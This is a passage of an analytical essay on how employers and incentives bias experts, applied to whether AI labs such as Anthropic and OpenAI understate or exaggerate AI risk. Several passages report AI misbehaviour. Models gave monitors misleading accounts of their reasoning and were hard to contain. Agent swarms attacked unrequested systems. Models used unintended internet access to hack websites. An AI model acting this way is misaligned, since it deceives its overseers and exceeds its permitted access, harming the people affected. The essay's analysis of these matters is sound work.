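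A more structured instrument seems to reduce an employer's influence, but experts still have to interpret the score. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier et al., 2015) surveyed evaluators about how they report Static-99R results. Those who usually worked for the defense preferred to quote reoffending rates for ordinary offenders over five years. Those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred rates for high-risk offenders over ten years, which make the same score sound more alarming. Because this was a survey, selection may explain some of the difference. Some AI tests are fixed and produce scores that require little judgment, but estimating the chance of a catastrophe requires even more judgment than scoring the PCL-R. If the pattern carries over to AI, an employer's influence should be largest on that estimate.

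### Taking a side without being paid for it

People can become biased toward a side even when very little money is at stake. In a series of experiments, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave students the same file about a road accident and randomly assigned each one to be the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Before negotiating, the students guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and they earned money or points toward their grade for a close guess. On average, the plaintiffs guessed almost twice as much as the defendants.

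*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a version in which the judge had awarded $30,560 and the two sides' guesses differed by about $21,800 on average. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, yet 35 percent of the pairs failed to settle within half an hour. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information, meaning that people on different sides read the same facts but give weight to different ones.

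Judgment can shift with even less at stake. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had law students argue assigned sides of a real insider trading case in class and then predict how the Supreme Court would rule. More than half of the students assigned to the government's side predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to the other side. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less, and they had no client or fee.

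*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people who have taken a side can judge impartially when they are paid to be accurate. Volunteers played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. After advising their clients, the agents wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million value that a panel of accounting and finance professors had given.

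On average, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. A skewed private valuation could not help the client, so the agents had presumably come to believe what they had argued. They knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

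The experimenters also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a good price, and others depended on the client for further business. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations, and even the agents on a flat fee leaned toward their clients. But the study had only 56 agents, divided among six combinations of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

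If these results hold outside the laboratory, money may matter mainly because it determines which side a person is on. An AI company that pays its safety researchers a fixed salary, with no shares and no bonus for a successful launch, would remove one incentive but might leave much of the bias in place. The same goes for a campaign group whose staff's pay doesn't depend on what they conclude.

### Small stakes and professional norms

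A $3 bonus gives people little reason to resist their own bias, and people whose careers depend on a correct answer might try harder. But the pressure to favor the client was also weak in these experiments. Murrie and colleagues point out that their experts spent only 15 minutes with the lawyer, while real experts may work with one for weeks or months and can seek out different records and interviews. Stronger pressure in real cases could explain the larger gap in the Texas trials, but so could the lawyers' choice of experts.

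Some evidence comes from people with more at stake. UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* describes a survey of 481 American lawyers, who were too confident about their own real cases. Spamann notes that such evidence can't isolate the effect of a role, because lawyers choose which side to work for. Babcock and Loewenstein also found signs of bias among negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, but lecture notes from MIT list strategic statements among the study's limitations. A negotiator may call an offer unfair as a tactic. Field experiments can avoid these problems. In one in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully after researchers changed who chose and paid them.

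High stakes improve judgment only if people find out when they were wrong. Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience corrects lawyers' judgment, because to learn from it lawyers would have to lose repeatedly and then blame their own predictions instead of the judges. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get much less feedback than lawyers do.

Professional norms are a better reason for doubt, because students in an experiment have no license or reputation to protect. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* notes that forensic psychologists have an ethical duty to be impartial, yet the experts who scored the offenders' files leaned toward their side. They also thought other people were the biased ones. Pacific Standard reports that experts in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and that older and younger experts suspected each other.

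Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each read five ambiguous cases and decided whether a company's accounts complied with accounting rules. Those who imagined the company had hired them approved the accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Even auditors who imagined the company as their client rejected its accounts in most cases, which suggests that norms restrain people, but they were somewhat more lenient. The auditors may all have been stricter than usual, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a criminal conviction.

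Reminding people of their duty does not seem to help. Spamann told some of his students that he now wanted the opinion of a "neutral, sober observer", and their predictions were just as biased. When Babcock and her colleagues warned negotiators about the bias, the negotiators expected to see it in their opponents but not in themselves. But asking negotiators to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses to about $4,700 and raised the settlement rate from 65 to 96 percent.

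Similar exercises have done less for expert witnesses. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. Some compared rival explanations in a structured table, and the rest used the standard German method, which also requires considering alternatives. The table made no significant difference. The side that had supposedly hired the participants didn't significantly change their credibility ratings either. It affected only which evidence they emphasized, with those working for the defense giving more weight to evidence that undermined the allegation. Who hires experts therefore doesn't always influence them, and when it does, a reader who looks only at the final verdict may miss it.

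### Grants, promotions and lunch

These experiments lasted hours or days, not the decades of a career. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The evidence for this slower effect is thinner because something that takes years is hard to study in an experiment.

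Funding can slowly change a researcher's judgment by affecting which questions she studies. Suppose the researcher with the 5 percent estimate applies for two grants, one to study how AI could help someone build a biological weapon and one to study how it could speed up vaccine development. Whichever she wins, after five years she will know far more about that subject and recall examples of it more easily. Her estimate may change even if the funder never asks for a particular conclusion. The tobacco companies' grants for research on genes and stress could have affected scientists in the same way.

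Promotion selects whose views get heard within an organization. Imagine a lab with 20 researchers, ten of whom put the risk at 1 percent and ten at 20 percent, for an average of 10.5 percent. If managers promote five of the less worried and one of the more worried, the new leaders average about 4 percent. This could happen even if the managers never asked anyone about AI risk, because researchers who raise fewer objections may finish more projects and be promoted for it. But junior staff will notice who gets promoted, and some may change what they write, or eventually what they think. At a safety organization, the same process could favor the most worried researchers.

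Personal relationships may also bias judgment. Moore and colleagues observe that auditors know their clients personally but not the investors who rely on their audits. Similarly, a safety researcher at a lab knows the colleagues whose launch a bad test result would delay, but not most of the people a dangerous model could harm. In one of the experiments with buyers and sellers, some agents chatted with their client for a few minutes first. This made no significant difference to their bias, but such a brief conversation is weak evidence about the effect of years of friendship.

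Some of what people learn informally from their colleagues is true. A researcher who joins a lab and becomes less worried may have learned how well its safeguards work, and one who joins a safety organization and becomes more worried may have learned how often safeguards fail. The forensic experts all had the same files, so better information could not explain the gap between the two sides, whereas people who disagree about AI risk have read different documents and talked to different colleagues. Recording researchers' risk estimates before and after they took a job would show whether they had changed their minds, but not whether they had good reasons. To find that out, someone would have to show both groups the same evidence and see how much they still disagreed.

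## Do AI labs understate the risks of their own models?

Outsiders can rarely compare what a frontier lab publishes about a danger with what its staff write in private. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read both a public and a private version of the same assessment for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR found the public wording too reassuring, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Other evidence that labs understate risk is less direct, mostly accounts from current and former staff and changes to the labs' safety policies. Labs have also disclosed much of the bad news about their models themselves, which is evidence of candor.

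### Reasons to prefer a reassuring verdict

A finding of danger can delay a release, so a lab that wants to release a model quickly has a reason to test it less thoroughly. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Testers with less time will tend to find fewer problems, even if nobody asks them to be lenient.

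A lab loses more by delaying when its rivals keep going. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals unless its AI took over the work of improving AI. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which would be hard to pay without new products. He also thought the filing played down the danger of AI "quite a lot".

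Many employees own shares in their lab. An engineer with $4 million in shares would lose $80,000 if her test result delayed a launch and the price fell 2 percent. But if she kept quiet and the model later caused a disaster, she could lose the whole $4 million, so shares also give her a reason to report problems early.

Safety policies can also put a less obvious pressure on labs to understate risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rulebook for severe risks, lists safeguards that the company plans to complete by the time AI has doubled the pace of its progress. They include keeping and analyzing logs of all critical development work, and ambitious projects to protect its models from the world's best-equipped attackers. Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026) that the company was not close to finishing them. A speedup of 2.03 rather than 1.97 could therefore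 have put Anthropic behind on its own plan, even though the two figures are almost the same as evidence about danger.

### The August 2026 risk report

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had as of July 15. One section covered automated research and the danger that AI helping to build its successors could make progress too fast to control. The doubling threshold is meant to give early warning of that danger.

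*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the definition. Anthropic has to observe or expect its models to improve as much in one year as they would have in two before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubled pace, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

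In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

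The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how unsure the company was. Suppose its private beliefs followed a bell curve centered on 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true speedup was above 2 would then be about 46 percent. If we lower the center to 1.8, because Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, the chance is still about 25 percent. Few people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would have guessed the chance was that high.

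METR concluded that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. A low risk and a crossed threshold are compatible, because the danger Anthropic fears most is far beyond a doubling. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of AI research that compounds until effective scale has grown at least a thousandfold within a year. If Anthropic understated anything here, it was how close it was to the warning threshold. METR did not dispute its conclusion about the July models themselves.

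The company's public position changed quickly in November.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the doubling threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Public risk report | Research is faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| November 2 | First amendment to the S-1 | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by July 15 |
| November 9 | Safety report on the model Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
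| November 10 | Second amendment to the S-1 | Anthropic has met it, judging by what it expects from future models |

Zinner found no separate announcement of the November 10 decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors got the news more prominently than the public did. This may be because American companies are liable for misleading statements in filings to investors. METR's investigation may also have had an effect, because it ended on October 29, a few days before the first amendment.

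### Could the August wording be innocent?

Honest people could easily have disagreed about whether AI R&D at Anthropic had become at least twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speedup of about 1.9 times. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks moved this estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

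Other figures from Anthropic look more damning than they are. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, calculated that this implied at least a doubling of each researcher's output. But the threshold concerns the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

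L = a²

where L is how many times faster researchers work and a is how many times faster they find better algorithms. If L is 2, a is only about 1.4. She estimates that doubling the overall pace takes an a of 2 to 3, and therefore an L of 4 to 9. Kwa's result was a lower limit, so it was compatible with a speedup on either side of the threshold. Cotra, who also works at METR but was not on the project, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it.

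People with no Anthropic shares also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organization, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is good evidence that a financial interest isn't needed to explain a low estimate. It doesn't explain why Anthropic told the public less about its uncertainty than it told METR.

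Confidentiality is one possible reason. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, defended the company's redactions of METR's work by saying the details could show other labs how to go faster. That is a reason to hide the indicators, but "roughly two" would hardly have helped rivals more than "less than two". Another possibility is that somebody shortened a long document and cut the caveats first, as often happens.

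One sentence is too little evidence to tell whether this was bias, and earlier mistakes help only a little. METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report. It found that the company had drawn too much from a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one, presumably in favor of the view that AI could not yet replace its researchers. If mistakes were equally likely to point in either direction, two mistakes would both be reassuring a quarter of the time by chance. A reviewer checking a claim that risk is low is also more likely to notice mistakes that make the risk look lower. METR thought the February evidence was inadequate but still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since.

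Anthropic's commercial incentives were also mixed. Its business plan depends on AI that speeds up AI research, so investors might have welcomed a figure above two. The pressure to stay below two came more from the safeguards than from the share sale.

### What insiders can say

The public often depends on insiders to learn what a lab has left out. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or mention the agreement, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign when he left that spring, and said the shares at stake made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman replied that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company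 then dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

A non-disparagement agreement would distort what the public hears through a selection effect, even if everyone at the lab judged the risks honestly. Suppose ten researchers leave, five because they are worried about safety and five for better jobs. If all ten sign, the five who are content can still praise the lab, but the five who are worried can't publicly criticize it.

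Labs may also hold back findings about less dramatic harms. In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left as the company became more reluctant to publish unwelcome findings about AI's effect on the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was under growing pressure to act as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that the company should still discuss hard subjects, but that it also had a responsibility to build solutions because it was putting the technology into the world. If Wired's sources are right, OpenAI has held back unfavorable results, as happened with the unpublished antidepressant trials.

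Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly criticized the industry when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. His concerns included unsafe development practices, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Coxon and Kokotajlo were both prepared to lose a great deal of money, so profit is unlikely to have been their motive, though they could be sincere and still be wrong about AI.

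Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that there was no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). That a senior employee said this in public suggests that Anthropic's staff have some freedom to speak. The company had rated the risk as low a few weeks earlier, but Mowshowitz notes that the August report covers misalignment risk only from existing models, and much of the worry inside the labs is about future models.

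Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that by November many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that gave the people monitoring them a misleading account of their reasoning. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told her they feared executives would put profits before safety.

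OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and the most worried have the most reason to talk to a reporter. The story is also weak evidence of understatement because it concerns models that the labs have not released or declared safe to release. The evidence would be much stronger if either company had published a reassuring assessment of the same models.

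### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Labs publish safety frameworks that specify which safeguards they will apply to which dangers. Since 2025, several have made those safeguards depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since the safeguards would protect society only if everyone did.

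In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company now keeps its own plans separate from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Zinner quotes the company as saying of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

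The labs' argument has some force. If a rival's unprotected model already creates a 5 percent chance of disaster, and a second would raise it to 6 percent, a lab that withheld the second model would give up the revenue from it and leave most of the danger in place. But if several labs reason like this, each can describe its own contribution as small while the total keeps growing. Anthropic's August report at least gives both the total risk and the part the company adds, which Mowshowitz welcomed. These clauses also let the lab judge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and the lab has an interest in the answer.

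A lab can also change the threshold. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its scaling policy that took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026, the last one a week before the cutoff date for the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rewrote two thresholds between its February and August reports. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic wrote that its models do not meet the new threshold but may significantly help people trying to make such weapons, so the models might well have met the old one.

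This also has an innocent explanation. The company wrote the first thresholds before anyone had seen models this capable, and vague wording needed fixing. Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to worry mainly about the new scenario but would not ignore the others. He expects labs to rewrite any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to act on obvious danger even when no threshold requires it. If he is right, labs' decisions depend more on their judgment than on their thresholds, although setting thresholds in advance was meant to reduce that dependence on judgment.

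### When labs report bad news about themselves

Anthropic's August report contains a lot that a company worried only about its image would have left out. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also said it had become less confident about some of its conclusions because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

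Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its biological and chemical weapons filters, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). He lists other admissions, including that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and that unrestricted AI agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. He had expected mistakes at least this bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

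Some of these admissions are also evidence that earlier assessments were too low. Anthropic now thinks it should have rated the misalignment risk in its February report as "low" instead of "very low". Mowshowitz also describes tests in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A lab can understate a risk because it hasn't noticed a problem, and changing how it pays its staff would fix that only if it also made them look harder.

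Anthropic has also let critics publish. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released the company's pilot risk report together with an independent review by METR. METR later published its verdicts that the February evidence was inadequate and that the August wording understated the speedup, although it had agreed to let Anthropic redact confidential details. As a result, the best-documented case of understatement comes from a lab that gave outsiders unusual access to its data. This does not show that Anthropic understates risk more than labs that give outsiders less access.

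Labs that speak openly about problems can also be accused of understating risks. After Anthropic warned in June 2026 about AI that improves itself, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agreed that the company was right to give a warning but argued that it had understated the risks. This is a disagreement about the danger of future AI, and unlike METR's finding, it doesn't depend on Anthropic having left out something it believed.

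Labs have sometimes accepted delays as well. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. On November 30 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A six-week delay is expensive for a company whose rivals are still training, and it is harder to dismiss as public relations than a warning is. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

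## Do AI labs exaggerate danger to sell products or win favorable rules?

Labs also face the opposite accusation, that they make AI sound more dangerous than they believe it is. Alexander distinguishes three versions. Danger could be advertising, because a frightening product sounds powerful. Talk of human extinction could distract people from the harms AI does now. And fear could lead governments to pass rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Each version predicts different behavior, so someone could accept one and reject the others.

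| Accusation | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger as advertising | Labs give their strongest warnings to customers and investors, who then pay more | Labs soften their warnings when they are selling something |
| Distant danger as a distraction | Labs avoid the harms their products cause today, and officials stop working on those harms | Labs publicize current harms, or accept limits on products that cause them |
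| Regulation as a barrier to competitors | Labs support rules that cost smaller rivals more, and oppose rules that bind only themselves | Labs support rules that mainly restrict whoever is ahead |

### The warnings of 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, a step toward selling shares to the public. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The idea therefore had wide support among staff before the chief executives took it up, though many of the signers presumably own shares too.

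On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing AI progress because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He warned that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Labs would keep training models under his proposal, and he thought they could carry it out "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

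*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Sam Altman took his own warnings to the United Nations, where the Security Council met on September 23 to discuss AI. In a story that ABC News published four days later, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

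Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, the most any company has raised in one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price of $83 a share was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The warnings came about ten weeks before the sale, but this timing is weak evidence of the motive behind them, because anyone who sincerely thought that AI had begun to accelerate that summer would also have spoken up around September.

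### Does danger sell?

If Anthropic's warnings about AI danger are advertising, it should have used them on investors too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of disasters too large for the insurance industry to cover. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the risk factors at 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250.

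Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence of a sales pitch. The founders' letter to shareholders is better evidence, and it connects power with danger: "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Ortutay notes that Anthropic also presented the share sale as a step toward reducing AI's risks. But Mowshowitz found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thought Anthropic wanted a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. This is closer to playing down the danger than to using it to sell shares.

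Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to whether the company exaggerates danger for commercial gain. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on November 30, the day Amodei published a second essay on pacing. They had opened at $111.50 on their first day, fallen to about $95 the same afternoon and dipped below $83 the following week, so an 8 percent move was not unusual. The essay also announced a delay in training and proposed new laws, and investors could have been reacting to any part of it.

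An accurate warning can advertise a product as well as a false one can, because a model that can break into computer systems is both dangerous and valuable to the people who defend them. So even if the price rose after every warning, that would not show that the warnings were exaggerated. To show exaggeration, a critic needs evidence that a lab's public statements are more alarming than its private beliefs. METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private risk reports suggested that the public ones were less alarming, at least on AI research.

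### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

The Associated Press story lists subjects that could get less attention because of talk about extinction, including the environmental effects of data centers, mass surveillance and the use of AI in war. Sarah Shoker, the former OpenAI team leader, said this puts Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position. This accusation could be true even if the labs aren't exaggerating the danger.

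The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that such a distraction occurred in 2023. It says concern about existential risk drew officials away from enforcing existing laws and led to voluntary arrangements that the industry helped to write. It cites Kamala Harris, then US vice president, who insisted in a speech given alongside that year's British AI safety summit that harms already occurring also demanded action.

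The same history also contains some evidence against this view. Two days before Harris spoke, President Biden signed an executive order that the institute itself praises for making government use of AI more accountable. Policy on present harms still moved forward that week, when attention to extinction was near its height. The summit may even have given Harris a larger audience. To know whether officials would have done more without the talk of extinction, we would need a comparison, such as a similar country where the subject never became prominent.

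The labs' conduct only partly fits the accusation. Amodei's September essay names cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks, and one of its two main reasons for slowing down is an incident that had already happened. Anthropic has also been in an open dispute with the US government over military use. Nolan reports that the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using its technology, and that the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. A company that wanted people to forget about AI in war would have had good reason to avoid that dispute. However, the essay does not list the environmental harm from data centers, and a slowdown that lets companies keep training does little to reduce it.

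### Rules that keep competitors out

The accusation that AI labs seek rules to keep out competitors draws on a theory from the economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A limit on new competitors is one of the most valuable things a government can give an established company, because a cash subsidy would attract newcomers who would take a share of it.

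Stigler argued that the public lets this happen mostly because each person loses too little to fight over. If a rule raises prices by $1 a year for each of 300 million people, and three companies split the money equally, each company gains $100 million a year and can hire many lobbyists, while each customer loses only a dollar. As evidence, Stigler looked at American states' truck weight limits in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, and where railroads carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

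The economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules often have sincere supporters too. Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons. Yandle's two groups are different people, but the head of an AI lab could belong to both, believing in the danger and profiting from the rule.

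A safety rule can become a barrier to smaller companies because much of its cost is fixed. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.1 percent of it, while a startup with $100 million pays half. The large lab might gain from such a rule even though it pays the same amount. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes the libertarian version of this complaint, arguing that fear of superintelligence is making AI more consolidated and less transparent.

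Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would have the government require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. Liability is a useful test case because a company pays more the more harm it does, whereas a testing requirement can cost a careful new company as much as a large, careless one.

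Regulatory capture is hard to prove. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic must first say what the public interest requires. That is already difficult for AI, because the answer depends on how dangerous AI is. If Amodei is right about the danger, strict rules could serve the public even if they also made Anthropic richer. Critics also can't yet show that policy has moved toward what the industry wants, because Congress has not enacted Amodei's proposals. Proving that the industry moved policy on purpose usually requires internal documents, like those of the tobacco companies.

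Research on capture in AI policy has so far mostly mapped how influence could work. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider, and 13 named advocacy. Ten named academic capture, nine the management of information, and seven each the media and the deference that high status brings. These counts reflect what experts notice and don't measure how much influence each channel has. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals, so they were more concerned about labs avoiding strict rules than about labs using them against rivals. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers more recently identified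 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events. News coverage is a good source for allegations of influence, but it is weaker evidence that the influence changed a law.

The labs' record on regulation is mixed. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that regulation was essential, and proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. This is the sort of rule Stigler had in mind, because newcomers would have needed permission to catch up. But in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic documentation and review requirements on the largest developers. Anthropic opposed it too, then told the governor that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". This opposition shows that the labs don't welcome every safety rule, and the AI Now Institute takes it as proof that their support for regulation was shallow. But it is poor evidence about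 whether they want barriers to entry. The bill spared smaller companies, so a lab that wanted an advantage over them would also have opposed it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and outlined a possible law. Its requirements for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators impose the fixed costs that could hurt small companies, though he would apply them to frontier developers. But he also proposed barring a lab that trains a significantly more capable model from using it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days. This would be hardest on whichever company was ahead, since its rivals could use the time to catch up. Amodei would also let the government block a dangerous model, even one that a lab uses only internally. A lab that merely wanted protection from competitors would take a large risk by proposing this.

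Amodei's call for companies to agree on limits is harder to interpret. Competitors who agree to produce less usually violate antitrust law, and he acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Companies forming a cartel would want that support, but so would companies that honestly wanted to slow down and feared that a rival would overtake them if they did it alone.

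### What slowing down cost the labs

Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. In November, it also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, which it called an experiment.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If the postponed model would have raised sales by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost the company roughly

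$16.8 billion × 6/13 × 0.2 ≈ $1.6 billion

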